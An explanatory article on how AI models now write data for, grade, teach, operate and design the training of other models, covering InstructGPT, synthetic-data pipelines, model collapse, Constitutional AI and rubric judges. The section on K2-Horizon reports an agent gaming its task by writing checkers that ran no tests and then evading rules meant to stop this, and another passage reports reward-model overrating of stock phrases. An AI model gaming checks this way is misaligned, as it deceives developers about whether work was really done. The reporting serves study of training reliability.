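# Using AI systems to train other AI models, and how to check claims that it was done

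## Where another model can take part in training

Companies build language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In the first, they train the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. This phase produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. The second phase, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers people, or an agent that carries out tasks by using tools over many steps.

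*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while the first phase of training fell from 67% to 7%. People once did most of the writing and judging that post-training needs, but other AI models now do much of it.

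### From base model to assistant

Suppose a base model is given the prompt "A train leaves at 14:35 and the journey takes 2 hours 50 minutes. When does it arrive? Explain it so that a ten-year-old can follow." The right answer is 17:25, but the model may well respond with another exercise about trains, because questions like this often appear in worksheets alongside more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to answer questions. People write good answers to prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make each token of those answers more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After thousands of examples, the model answers questions in general, including ones that nobody wrote an example for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes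 the best-known early recipe, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers for this stage, using about 13,000 prompts.

Picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one, so in the next stage a contractor ranks answers written by the fine-tuned model. The model might produce four answers to the train question. One counts forward to 15:00 and then adds the rest, one states 17:25 with no working, one is correct but reads like a manual, and one gives "16:85". OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons.

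The developers then train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, call the preferred answer y₁ and the other y₂. Training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores therefore works as a prediction of what a person would choose: a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. People are not very consistent about this themselves. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings had played no part in the training 69.6% of the time, which is not far behind.

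Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The model in training writes fresh answers to the train question, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Nobody has to read the answers. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used here carried no human labels at all. The danger is that the model drifts towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting. Leaving out an optional extra term, the training maximised

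r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The recipe worked well enough that contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion.

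A short program can grade part of the train question by checking whether the answer ends with 17:25 and returning 1 or 0. This is a verifiable reward, and unit tests do the same job for computer code. A fluent wrong answer scores 0. But the check covers only half of the prompt, because the answer that reads like a timetable manual also scores 1. The developer still needs a person, a reward model or some other model to judge whether a ten-year-old could follow the answer.

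### From three stages to many teachers

The InstructGPT pipeline of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning was the standard recipe in 2022 and 2023. By late 2024 the make-up of the data had changed. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes Tülu 3, an open recipe that began with about a million fine-tuning examples, most of them synthetic, then used about a million preference pairs, and ended with a small run on verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, centred on large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems and drew much of its fine-tuning data from its own earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model). In 2026 many developers began to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and search, and then to merge them into one model by using them all as its teachers. Xiaomi set out this pattern in January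 in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek used more than ten teachers in April, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reported twelve in July, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported two in November. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) say developers made the change partly because training mathematics, code and agent tasks in one run eventually improves one skill while weakening another, and partly because separate teams can build specialists in parallel. They also list exceptions, such as Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

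### Five jobs

People now do less of the work of training models. In the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that developers no longer use much human-written demonstration data, that synthetic data probably has a much bigger role than human preferences, and that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. He limits this to what is openly known, and the leading American companies publish little about their recipes. As human work has declined, models have taken on five jobs: writing examples, grading outputs, acting as teacher, operating the training run and devising the method.

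**Writing examples.** A stronger model can write the worked answer to the train question that a contractor would have written in 2022. It can also write the question itself, and thousands of variants with different times and readers. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B supplied most of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples, and Xiaomi's own specialist checkpoints wrote the answers in its fine-tuning set of millions of samples. The tasks are increasingly synthetic too. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists roughly 320,000 agent tasks, of which about 230,000 have synthesised prompts. People still decide which skills the examples should cover, which model writes them and which examples to discard. Xiaomi's engineers, for instance, built about 30,000 command-line tasks from questions on Stack Overflow and its sister sites, and discarded those that were too easy or that they could not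 mark reliably.

**Grading outputs.** In a sense, a model has done this job from the start, because InstructGPT's reward model was a separate network, with 6 billion weights, that scored models of up to 175 billion. But that network learned its standard from contractors' rankings. A judge model is a general language model that reads the answer and applies a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the train question, the rubric might ask whether the answer states 17:25, whether it breaks the journey into steps, and whether it avoids words a child would not know. Xiaomi uses rubrics of this kind for helpfulness and safety. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models and had the model in training act as its own judge, using reinforcement learning to improve its judging as well. Instead of ranking answers, people write the criteria, choose which tasks a program can check instead,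 and label a small set of examples to check the judge's grading.

**Acting as teacher.** A teacher model provides its probabilities for the next token at every point, which is much more information than the finished text provided by a model that writes examples. Suppose the student, working on the train question, has written "The train arrives at 17:". The teacher might put 97% on "25" and spread the rest over every other token in its vocabulary, and training moves the student's probabilities towards that pattern. This is called distillation, which causes confusion because people also use the term for training on the outputs of a competitor's model. In the conversation published by Interconnects, Timbers distinguishes that practice from merging specialists that a company has trained itself, and suspects that the Chinese laboratories do both. People choose the teachers, which kinds of prompt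 each one covers, and how much weight each one gets.

**Operating the training run.** The model does an engineer's work: it prepares the configuration, starts the job, watches the measurements and finds out why something has broken. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), an early first-hand account, reports that the research team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for that release, track patterns over the course of training and propose fixes. OpenAI called the model "instrumental in creating itself", which is a strong description of those tasks. By July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) described such work as routine for the company's researchers. It also reported that the flagship model, Sol, had post-trained the smaller Luna, although an OpenAI employee explained in an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller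 Luna model* that most of the configuration already existed. When an agent operates the run, people can still make the important choices, including the base model, the recipe, the budget and whether the result is good enough to release.

**Devising the method.** An agent can also search for a better training method. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on how a weak model can usefully supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between the two that the training recovers, where 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. Two researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached 0.23 with a pair of small open models. Instances of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. People had set the problem and the measure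 of success, and the agents decided nearly everything else. The Decoder reported that there were nine instances, each given a deliberately vague starting direction and otherwise left to work alone, and that the gain vanished in production. In August Anthropic published a follow-up report in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception and sycophancy.

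Operating a training process and devising one are hard to tell apart when an agent gets only a goal and a budget. *PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under these conditions. The agent receives a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single graphics processor, and has to raise the model's score. It must find or generate data, choose a training recipe, run it and try again. By November researchers were training agents for this kind of work, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce practice tasks for them in bulk.

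### What "model A trained model B" can mean

The sentence "model A trained model B" can refer to any of the five jobs. In 2022, one could defensibly have said that a 6-billion-weight network trained InstructGPT, since that network supplied every reward during the reinforcement learning. In 2024, one could have said that GPT-4o helped to train Tülu 3. Neither statement implies that a model chose a setting or started a training run.

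Xiaomi's report gives three grounds for saying that AI models trained MiMo-V2-Flash. Specialist checkpoints wrote the fine-tuning answers, a judge model graded outputs, and specialists then taught the final model. But Xiaomi's engineers describe a recipe they designed themselves, and nothing in their account of those three jobs suggests that an agent ran the training. A reader who heard only that AI models trained it could easily assume that an agent did.

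The date also matters. Models were routinely used to write examples, grade and teach before 2026, even if the scale has grown since. The company accounts described above of agents operating training runs or devising methods all date from February 2026 or later. The same headline can therefore describe a routine step in making almost any recent model, or a change in who does the research. Telling which requires knowing what model A produced. If it produced text, scores or token probabilities, people may still have made every decision about the training.

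## Having a model write the training data

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has written wholly or partly, and its volume has grown quickly. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training compares some well-known public datasets. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The average example grew from about 190 tokens to more than 8,000, largely because newer examples include long reasoning before the answer. Developers now also use synthetic data in the first phase of training. A team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

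The basic procedure has changed less. Developers choose seed prompts, have a model write new prompts from them, sample several answers to each, keep the answers that pass a check, remove duplicates and questions that appear in tests, and train a model on the rest. Much of the public evidence on these choices comes from more than 1,000 controlled experiments that Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) reported in *OpenThoughts*. They varied one step at a time, built 31,600 examples with each variant, fine-tuned the same model of about 7 billion weights on them, and compared average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. Their results are about supervised fine-tuning of a small model on a stronger model's reasoning, and may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

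### Choosing seeds and writing prompts

A seed gives the model something to vary. Without one, the model tends to return the same few questions with the numbers changed. With the train question from the previous section as a seed, the model might write a question about a ferry that leaves at 22:50 and takes 3 hours 25 minutes, which is slightly harder because the ferry arrives the next day. Web pages, textbooks and code can also serve as seeds.

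*AutoGym* (2026) traces the practice to Self-Instruct, in which a model wrote its own training instructions, and Evol-Instruct, in which repeated rewriting made instructions more complex. One weakness it points out is that models can generally solve tasks that a model of the same class wrote in a single pass.

Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources of questions, some human-written and some model-written, and found that neither kind was clearly better. In mathematics, the best model-written source gave a score of 58.8 and the best human-written one 58.5. The choice of source mattered far more, and the best source of coding questions scored 17 points higher than the worst. Combining many sources did not help. Coding questions from the top two sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the top sixteen.

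The K2-Horizon team, by contrast, calls diversity its primary focus. This conflicts with Guha and colleagues' position less than it seems to, because the two teams added variety in different ways. Guha and colleagues added lower-ranked sources, so each new source was worse than the ones before it. The K2-Horizon team mostly varied how it used a good source, by changing the style of a task, its level of detail and the number of hints. It also found that keeping one detail fixed hurt the trained model. In every record of an agent working on one large set of coding tasks, the code was in a folder called /workspace. The trained model kept looking for that folder in tests where the code was somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40% when the task did not name the right folder.

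Developers can also discard easy questions before generating the training answers. Guha and colleagues had a small model rate the difficulty of coding questions and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, they kept the questions that got the longest responses. Compared with random selection, the best filter raised scores by about 6 points in code and 4 in mathematics.

### Sampling answers and keeping the correct ones

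The developer next chooses which model writes the answers. A model with higher benchmark scores can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored well above QwQ-32B on several of the benchmarks. To find the best teacher, a developer has to try out candidates on a small scale.

Sampling several answers to each question is a cheap way to enlarge a data set. Guha and colleagues settled on sixteen, having found that fewer questions with more answers each worked about as well as the reverse. Several attempts also allow rejection sampling, in which the developer checks every answer and discards the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

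1 − (1 − p)^k

With eight attempts, the results depend heavily on difficulty:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct answer in 8 attempts | Average number of correct answers in 8 | Attempts needed for an 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.4 | 35 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 | 177 |

The kept data therefore leans towards easy problems. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of problems that the model solves 20% of the time and 1% of the time, gives each problem the same number of attempts, and keeps every correct answer. The easier half then supplies 95% of the training data. *DART-Math* (2024) found this pattern in a data set built from competition problems. The hardest of five levels had the most questions originally, but rejection sampling kept no answers for more than half of them, and the level ended up with only 10.5%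 of the answers. The models were capable of more, since with enough attempts they reached a correct answer on over 99% of a set of test problems.

One remedy is to make more attempts at harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of 2 attempts in a first round, 10 in a second and 100 in a third, with each round concentrating on harder problems. By the formula above, a problem with a 1% success rate has a 68% chance of at least one correct answer over all 112 attempts. However, making many attempts at the hardest problems may waste money, because *HS-STaR* (2025) reports that they teach a model much less than problems near the edge of its ability. Checking only the final number also accepts faulty derivations that happen to reach it, and these make up a larger share of the kept answers when sound derivations are rare.

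The K2-Horizon team used a different remedy on its hardest tasks. A second model, which could see the reference solution and the hidden tests, found the mistakes in a failed attempt and inserted hints into the solver's reasoning without revealing the solution. Rerunning the failures this way raised the share of tasks with at least one success from 54% to 73%.

Evidence is mixed on whether checking the generated answers improves training. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers for each experiment, filtered them in various ways and trained on 31,600 of those that remained. In mathematics, the average score was 40.0 when a GPT model verified the answers and 41.6 when answers were picked at random. No filter in any subject improved results enough to justify discarding data, so they dropped the step. The K2-Horizon team also trained on largely unverified data, and replayed the correct examples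 in the final phase. Its stated reason is that a failed attempt can still teach useful habits, such as exploring the code and recovering from errors, but it did not isolate this effect in an experiment. By contrast, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset did much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written set.

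The strength of the teacher probably explains much of this. When a much stronger model writes the answers, even its wrong answers contain a lot of sound reasoning, and filtering them out also removes hard questions. A model that learns from its own answers gets new information mainly from the check on whether they are correct. That check also doesn't stop traits from passing unnoticed from one model to the next, which a later section covers.

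For much text, no program can decide whether an answer is right. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA had one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, translate English documents into twelve Indian languages, compare each translation with its source and score it from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75, had the same model rewrite the rest, and discarded those that failed again. This pipeline and a similar one for ten more languages produced about 2.83 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then included 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, part synthetic and part natural, in a training stage of 100 billion tokens, and scores on five Indian-language benchmarks rose by between 5 and 10 points. The result does not show how much of the gain came from the synthetic part. NVIDIA also acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations, which is one of several judging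 errors that the next section examines.

### Removing duplicates and test questions

Removing duplicates stops a few popular questions from dominating the data. The benefit seems modest. Guha and colleagues tried keeping all duplicates, removing exact copies and removing near copies, and found no clear trend.

Test questions in the training data are a more serious problem, because a model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well without the skill that the benchmark measures. Synthetic data gives them another way in, since a developer may use as seeds benchmark problems or the same documents that the benchmark's writers used. Developers usually check for this by searching for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The K2-Horizon team searched for shared runs of 8 tokens, extended each match as far as it went, gave more weight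 to rare wording, and deleted any document whose overlap scored 0.85 or more. The search covered most of the pre-training data and found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 85% of the matches were with two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Even in the worst-affected data set, only 0.026% of documents matched.

*MiST* (2026), on training models for cybersecurity, reports a far higher removal rate of 3.78%. Its filter deleted any sample that shared even one run of 13 tokens with a benchmark. Most of the deleted samples were synthetic texts based on public catalogues of software vulnerabilities and attack techniques, and the benchmarks cite the same entries. A high removal rate may therefore reflect an aggressive filter as much as contaminated data.

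Both methods look for copied wording, so they can miss a reworded question. If a benchmark contains the train question and a model writes "A train departs at 14:35 and travels for 170 minutes," the problem and the answer are the same, but the two versions share no long run of words. The K2-Horizon team says that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated questions. A developer that says it has removed test questions usually means that it has removed copies. Stronger evidence comes from tests that were not used during development. Guha and colleagues set four benchmarks aside and ran them only after the pipeline experiments were over.

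After these steps, the training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The final OpenThoughts set had 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Guha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on it. The model scored 53% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and one of the four benchmarks held back, which was 15 points more than a comparable model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

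Choosing a data recipe from small runs is known to be risky because the ranking may change in larger models. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixes of pre-training data on models with 1.5 billion weights. The mix richest in instruction-style examples had the highest average score, 40.5, and the mix richest in web text had the lowest, 36.6. But when the team extrapolated from many small runs to a model with 31 billion weights, the web-heavy mix came out ahead, 57.4 to 55.1. The team built its large models on that mix, so there is no direct comparison at full size.

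### Writing the task and its checker together

Reinforcement learning needs a task, an environment to carry it out in, and a checker that gives the reward. Models now write all three. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes one such package, which contains an instruction, an environment with its input files, a reference solution, test scripts, and a configuration file that limits computing resources.

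The order in which a model writes the parts matters because they have to fit together. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model starts from a scenario, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designs the smallest database that supports all ten and fills it with records. Next it writes the tools an agent uses to read and change those records, and then the code and criteria for judging success. The pipeline runs the code as it goes and returns failures to the model to fix.

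A model-written environment can run without errors and still contain impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in raw model-written web environments were feasible, and that three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%. An agent that attempts an impossible task gets a reward of 0, just as it would for a mistake, so training on the raw environments taught it little. Training on the repaired ones worked better. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses a program for each task to guard against impossible tasks. The program first carries out the desired steps to confirm that they are possible, then supplies the conditions for the reward.

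The K2-Horizon team avoided part of the problem by starting from real pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that the project had accepted. Each one comes with a working solution. A model rewrote the change as an assignment, and an agent then built the environment and the checker. The team kept an environment only if the checker rejected the original code and accepted the code with the real solution added.

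The agent soon found an easier way to meet that condition. Some of its checkers ran no tests and only looked for the files that the solution adds, which are missing before the change and present after it. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and here the agent did it while building the reward for another model. The team added rules to catch the known tricks, but agents got around them with custom commands. The team then had a judge model read each checker and the record of its run to confirm that the result came from real tests. Finally, a solver attempted every accepted task, and another judge checked each attempt for 18 kinds of failure, such as a missing package or tests that never ran. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team used the best 38,000 for reinforcement learning.

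A checker can also be too strict. *LiteCoder-Terminal* notes that when a model writes the tests after the reference solution, the tests can easily fit that one solution and reject other valid ones. Running different solvers helps expose this. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), several different open models attempt each task, and five quality tests based on the results determine whether the task is accepted or sent back for revision.

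### Model collapse

If models learn from text that earlier models wrote, errors might build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses the rare facts, styles and events in the tails of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

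Sampling is part of the mechanism. Something with probability q is absent from a sample of M items with probability (1 − q)^M. A fact that appears once in 10,000 items therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. If the next model is trained only on a sample that lacks the fact, it cannot learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, which they fine-tuned on a set of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the output, which was the same size as the original dataset. They then repeated the process. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain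 about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.) By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

This second result received less attention than the jackrabbits, but the main reply builds on the same idea. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the old stories or was added to the original stories and everything written since. Error rose with each generation when the stories were replaced, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. Accumulating stories also meant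 more training data, so the researchers ran a control in which the data grew at the same rate but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also worked out the case of linear regression, where each round of fitting adds some noise. Taking the error from the first round as 1, the error after n rounds is

- n, if new data replaces old data of the same size;
- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if the data is all synthetic but grows each round;
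- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if synthetic data joins the original.

After ten rounds these come to 10, about 2.9 and about 1.5. The first two grow without limit, and the third never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Even when the error stays bounded, it can be larger than it would be with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a paper on weighting real and synthetic data, cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating too much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible result in a statistical model, where collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone but avoidable in a mixture if the synthetic part stays below a certain amount. Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves saw some loss of detail in image models. Even with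 the original photographs kept, later generations of faces no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. By some of these, Shumailov's language models did not collapse, because their error levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that discarding all earlier data at every step is unrealistic, since developers keep adding to what they have, but they do regard the loss of rare material as a real threat. Two of the four researchers, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so their assessment is not fully independent.

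Later work at larger scale found mixed results that depended on the kind of text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and invented textbooks on their own were clearly worse. The study covered only one generation of models, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over many generations.

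In his lecture, Lambert calls collapse "an outdated worry" for post-training. He attributes collapse mostly to unfiltered loops in which a single model trains on its own output, and says that developers avoid it with human data, varied teachers, removal of duplicates and strong filters. The evidence supports him on average performance but is weaker on rare knowledge, whose loss an average score can easily hide.

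The loops that he excludes still fail. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models of 1 to 7 billion weights for five rounds on 5,000 programs that the models had written themselves. Every model scored lower at the end than at the start under every filter. On a test of writing short programs, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 37.2% to 4.3% with no filter, to 9.8% when the filter kept only programs that compiled, and to 12.2% when the model graded its own work. Compiling is a weak check because a program can compile and run but still do the wrong thing.

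Song and colleagues also prove that self-grading can stop working altogether. If a model gives all of its likely outputs the same chance κ of acceptance, an output with probability p has probability pκ/κ = p among the accepted ones, so the filter changes nothing. They conclude that a stable loop needs a check from outside the model. Their results only partly support this, because self-grading gave the best final score on that test for three of the four models. None of the filters ran the programs against unit tests, the outside check that developers of code models would normally use.

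## Having a model grade the outputs

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model in training writes. Lambert notes that current training relies heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check, and cost is a large part of the reason. In his lecture, he estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and that one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent.

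He also cites a rule of thumb from early debates about the practice that human labels have much more noise than model labels but less bias. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of labels. But if a judge model consistently scores long answers slightly too high, the model in training learns to write long answers.

### Constitutional AI

Lambert credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI method with starting this field. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. Their "constitution" was a set of 16 principles, which they admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. They started with a model that had already been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but had not been trained to avoid harm.

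1. **Critique and revision.** The model receives a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and names an app that would do it. An instruction then asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A further instruction asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the idea. The team repeated this four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. It used 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest.
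2. **Fine-tuning.** The team trained a base model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.
3. **AI preferences.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A second model, the feedback model, sees both answers and one principle, and has to choose A or B. The label is the probability that it gives to each letter.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The team trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it in the same way as OpenAI had for InstructGPT.

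The labels in step 3 are "soft". If the feedback model puts 80% on A, the reward model's target is 0.8 instead of 1. With q as the target and d as the gap between the two scores, r(x, A) − r(x, B), the usual loss becomes

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = q. A target of 0.8 therefore asks for a gap of about 1.4, whereas a target of 1 would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found soft labels much better than hard ones. When they let the feedback model reason before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and training on them led to more extreme answers. They got the best results by forcing those probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

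The crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the new one less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. It also hardly ever gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team told these workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. People still supplied every helpfulness label, so the method replaced only part of the human work.

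Too much training produced a new fault. The model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. The reward model evidently scored such phrases highly, so training reinforced them.

### Rubrics and judges that reason

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, whereas a rubric can be specific to one. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. The version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team at the data company Scale AI, gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid:

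R = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

with every weight counted as positive in the sums. Suppose that the rubric for the train question gives 5 for stating 17:25, 3 for working in steps, 2 for words a ten-year-old knows and −2 for irrelevant material. None of the four answers below contains irrelevant material.

| Answer | States 17:25 (5) | Steps (3) | Simple words (2) | Nothing irrelevant (2) | Reward |
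|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts forward to 15:00, then adds the rest | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but reads like a manual | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.83 |
| States 17:25 with no working | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Works in simple steps to "16:85" | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.58 |

The wrong answer still gets more than half of the reward. One way to prevent this is to make some criteria compulsory, as in an example rubric in Lambert's lecture that separates "hard rules" from softer principles. Partial credit can also mislead people. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, using the criteria it applies to its employees. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

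A conventional reward model outputs a score directly, while a generative one writes text first. *Think Twice* (2025) separates generative models that write a critique from more advanced ones that reason at length before deciding. The developer can then use the probability of the verdict, rather than the verdict itself, as the reward, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. For numerical grades, the reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a grade of 7 and 40% to an 8 gives a reward of 7.4, so two answers that would both have received a 7 can get different rewards.

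Reinforcement learning can train the judge too, if the right verdict is known. *Libra* (2025) gets its verdicts from reasoning problems with checkable answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, uses grades from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate its reasoning. They then gave each small judge a reward of 1 − (error)²/81, or −1 if it produced no valid grade. Longer reasoning improved agreement with gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement, a judge that reasoned for about 43 tokens scored 80, one that used 200 scored 86, and one that used 980 scored 89. Running the judge took a lot of computing because it had to reason about every answer. Liu and colleagues needed as many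 machines to run the judge as to train the model it graded.

### Testing a judge before using it

Suppose that a model in training gets 5% of hard questions right, and that the judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are right, and the judge passes 45 of them. It also passes 95 of the 950 wrong ones. It has rewarded 140 answers, and only 45 of those, or 32%, are right. In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass, the share of rewarded answers that are right is

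pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When the model gets half of the questions right, 90% of the answers that the same judge rewards are right. To do as well at p = 5%, the judge could pass only about 0.5% of wrong answers. A judge that looks good on ordinary questions can therefore be poor on the questions the model still has to learn. If the judge's errors are random, training can still make progress, because a right answer is nine times as likely to pass as a wrong one, but the errors are dangerous when the wrong answers that pass have something in common.

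**Agreement with people.** The usual first test compares the judge's verdicts with human labels. People also disagree with one another, which limits how high agreement can go. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of 81–82% between people on one set of chat questions, and 80–85% between people and GPT-4. A single agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of the judge's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible judges with the majority vote of three leading models. Those three models had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The results below are for medical questions and are given as shares of all verdicts on individual criteria.

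| Judge | Agreed with the majority | Wrongly credited a criterion | Wrongly refused one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

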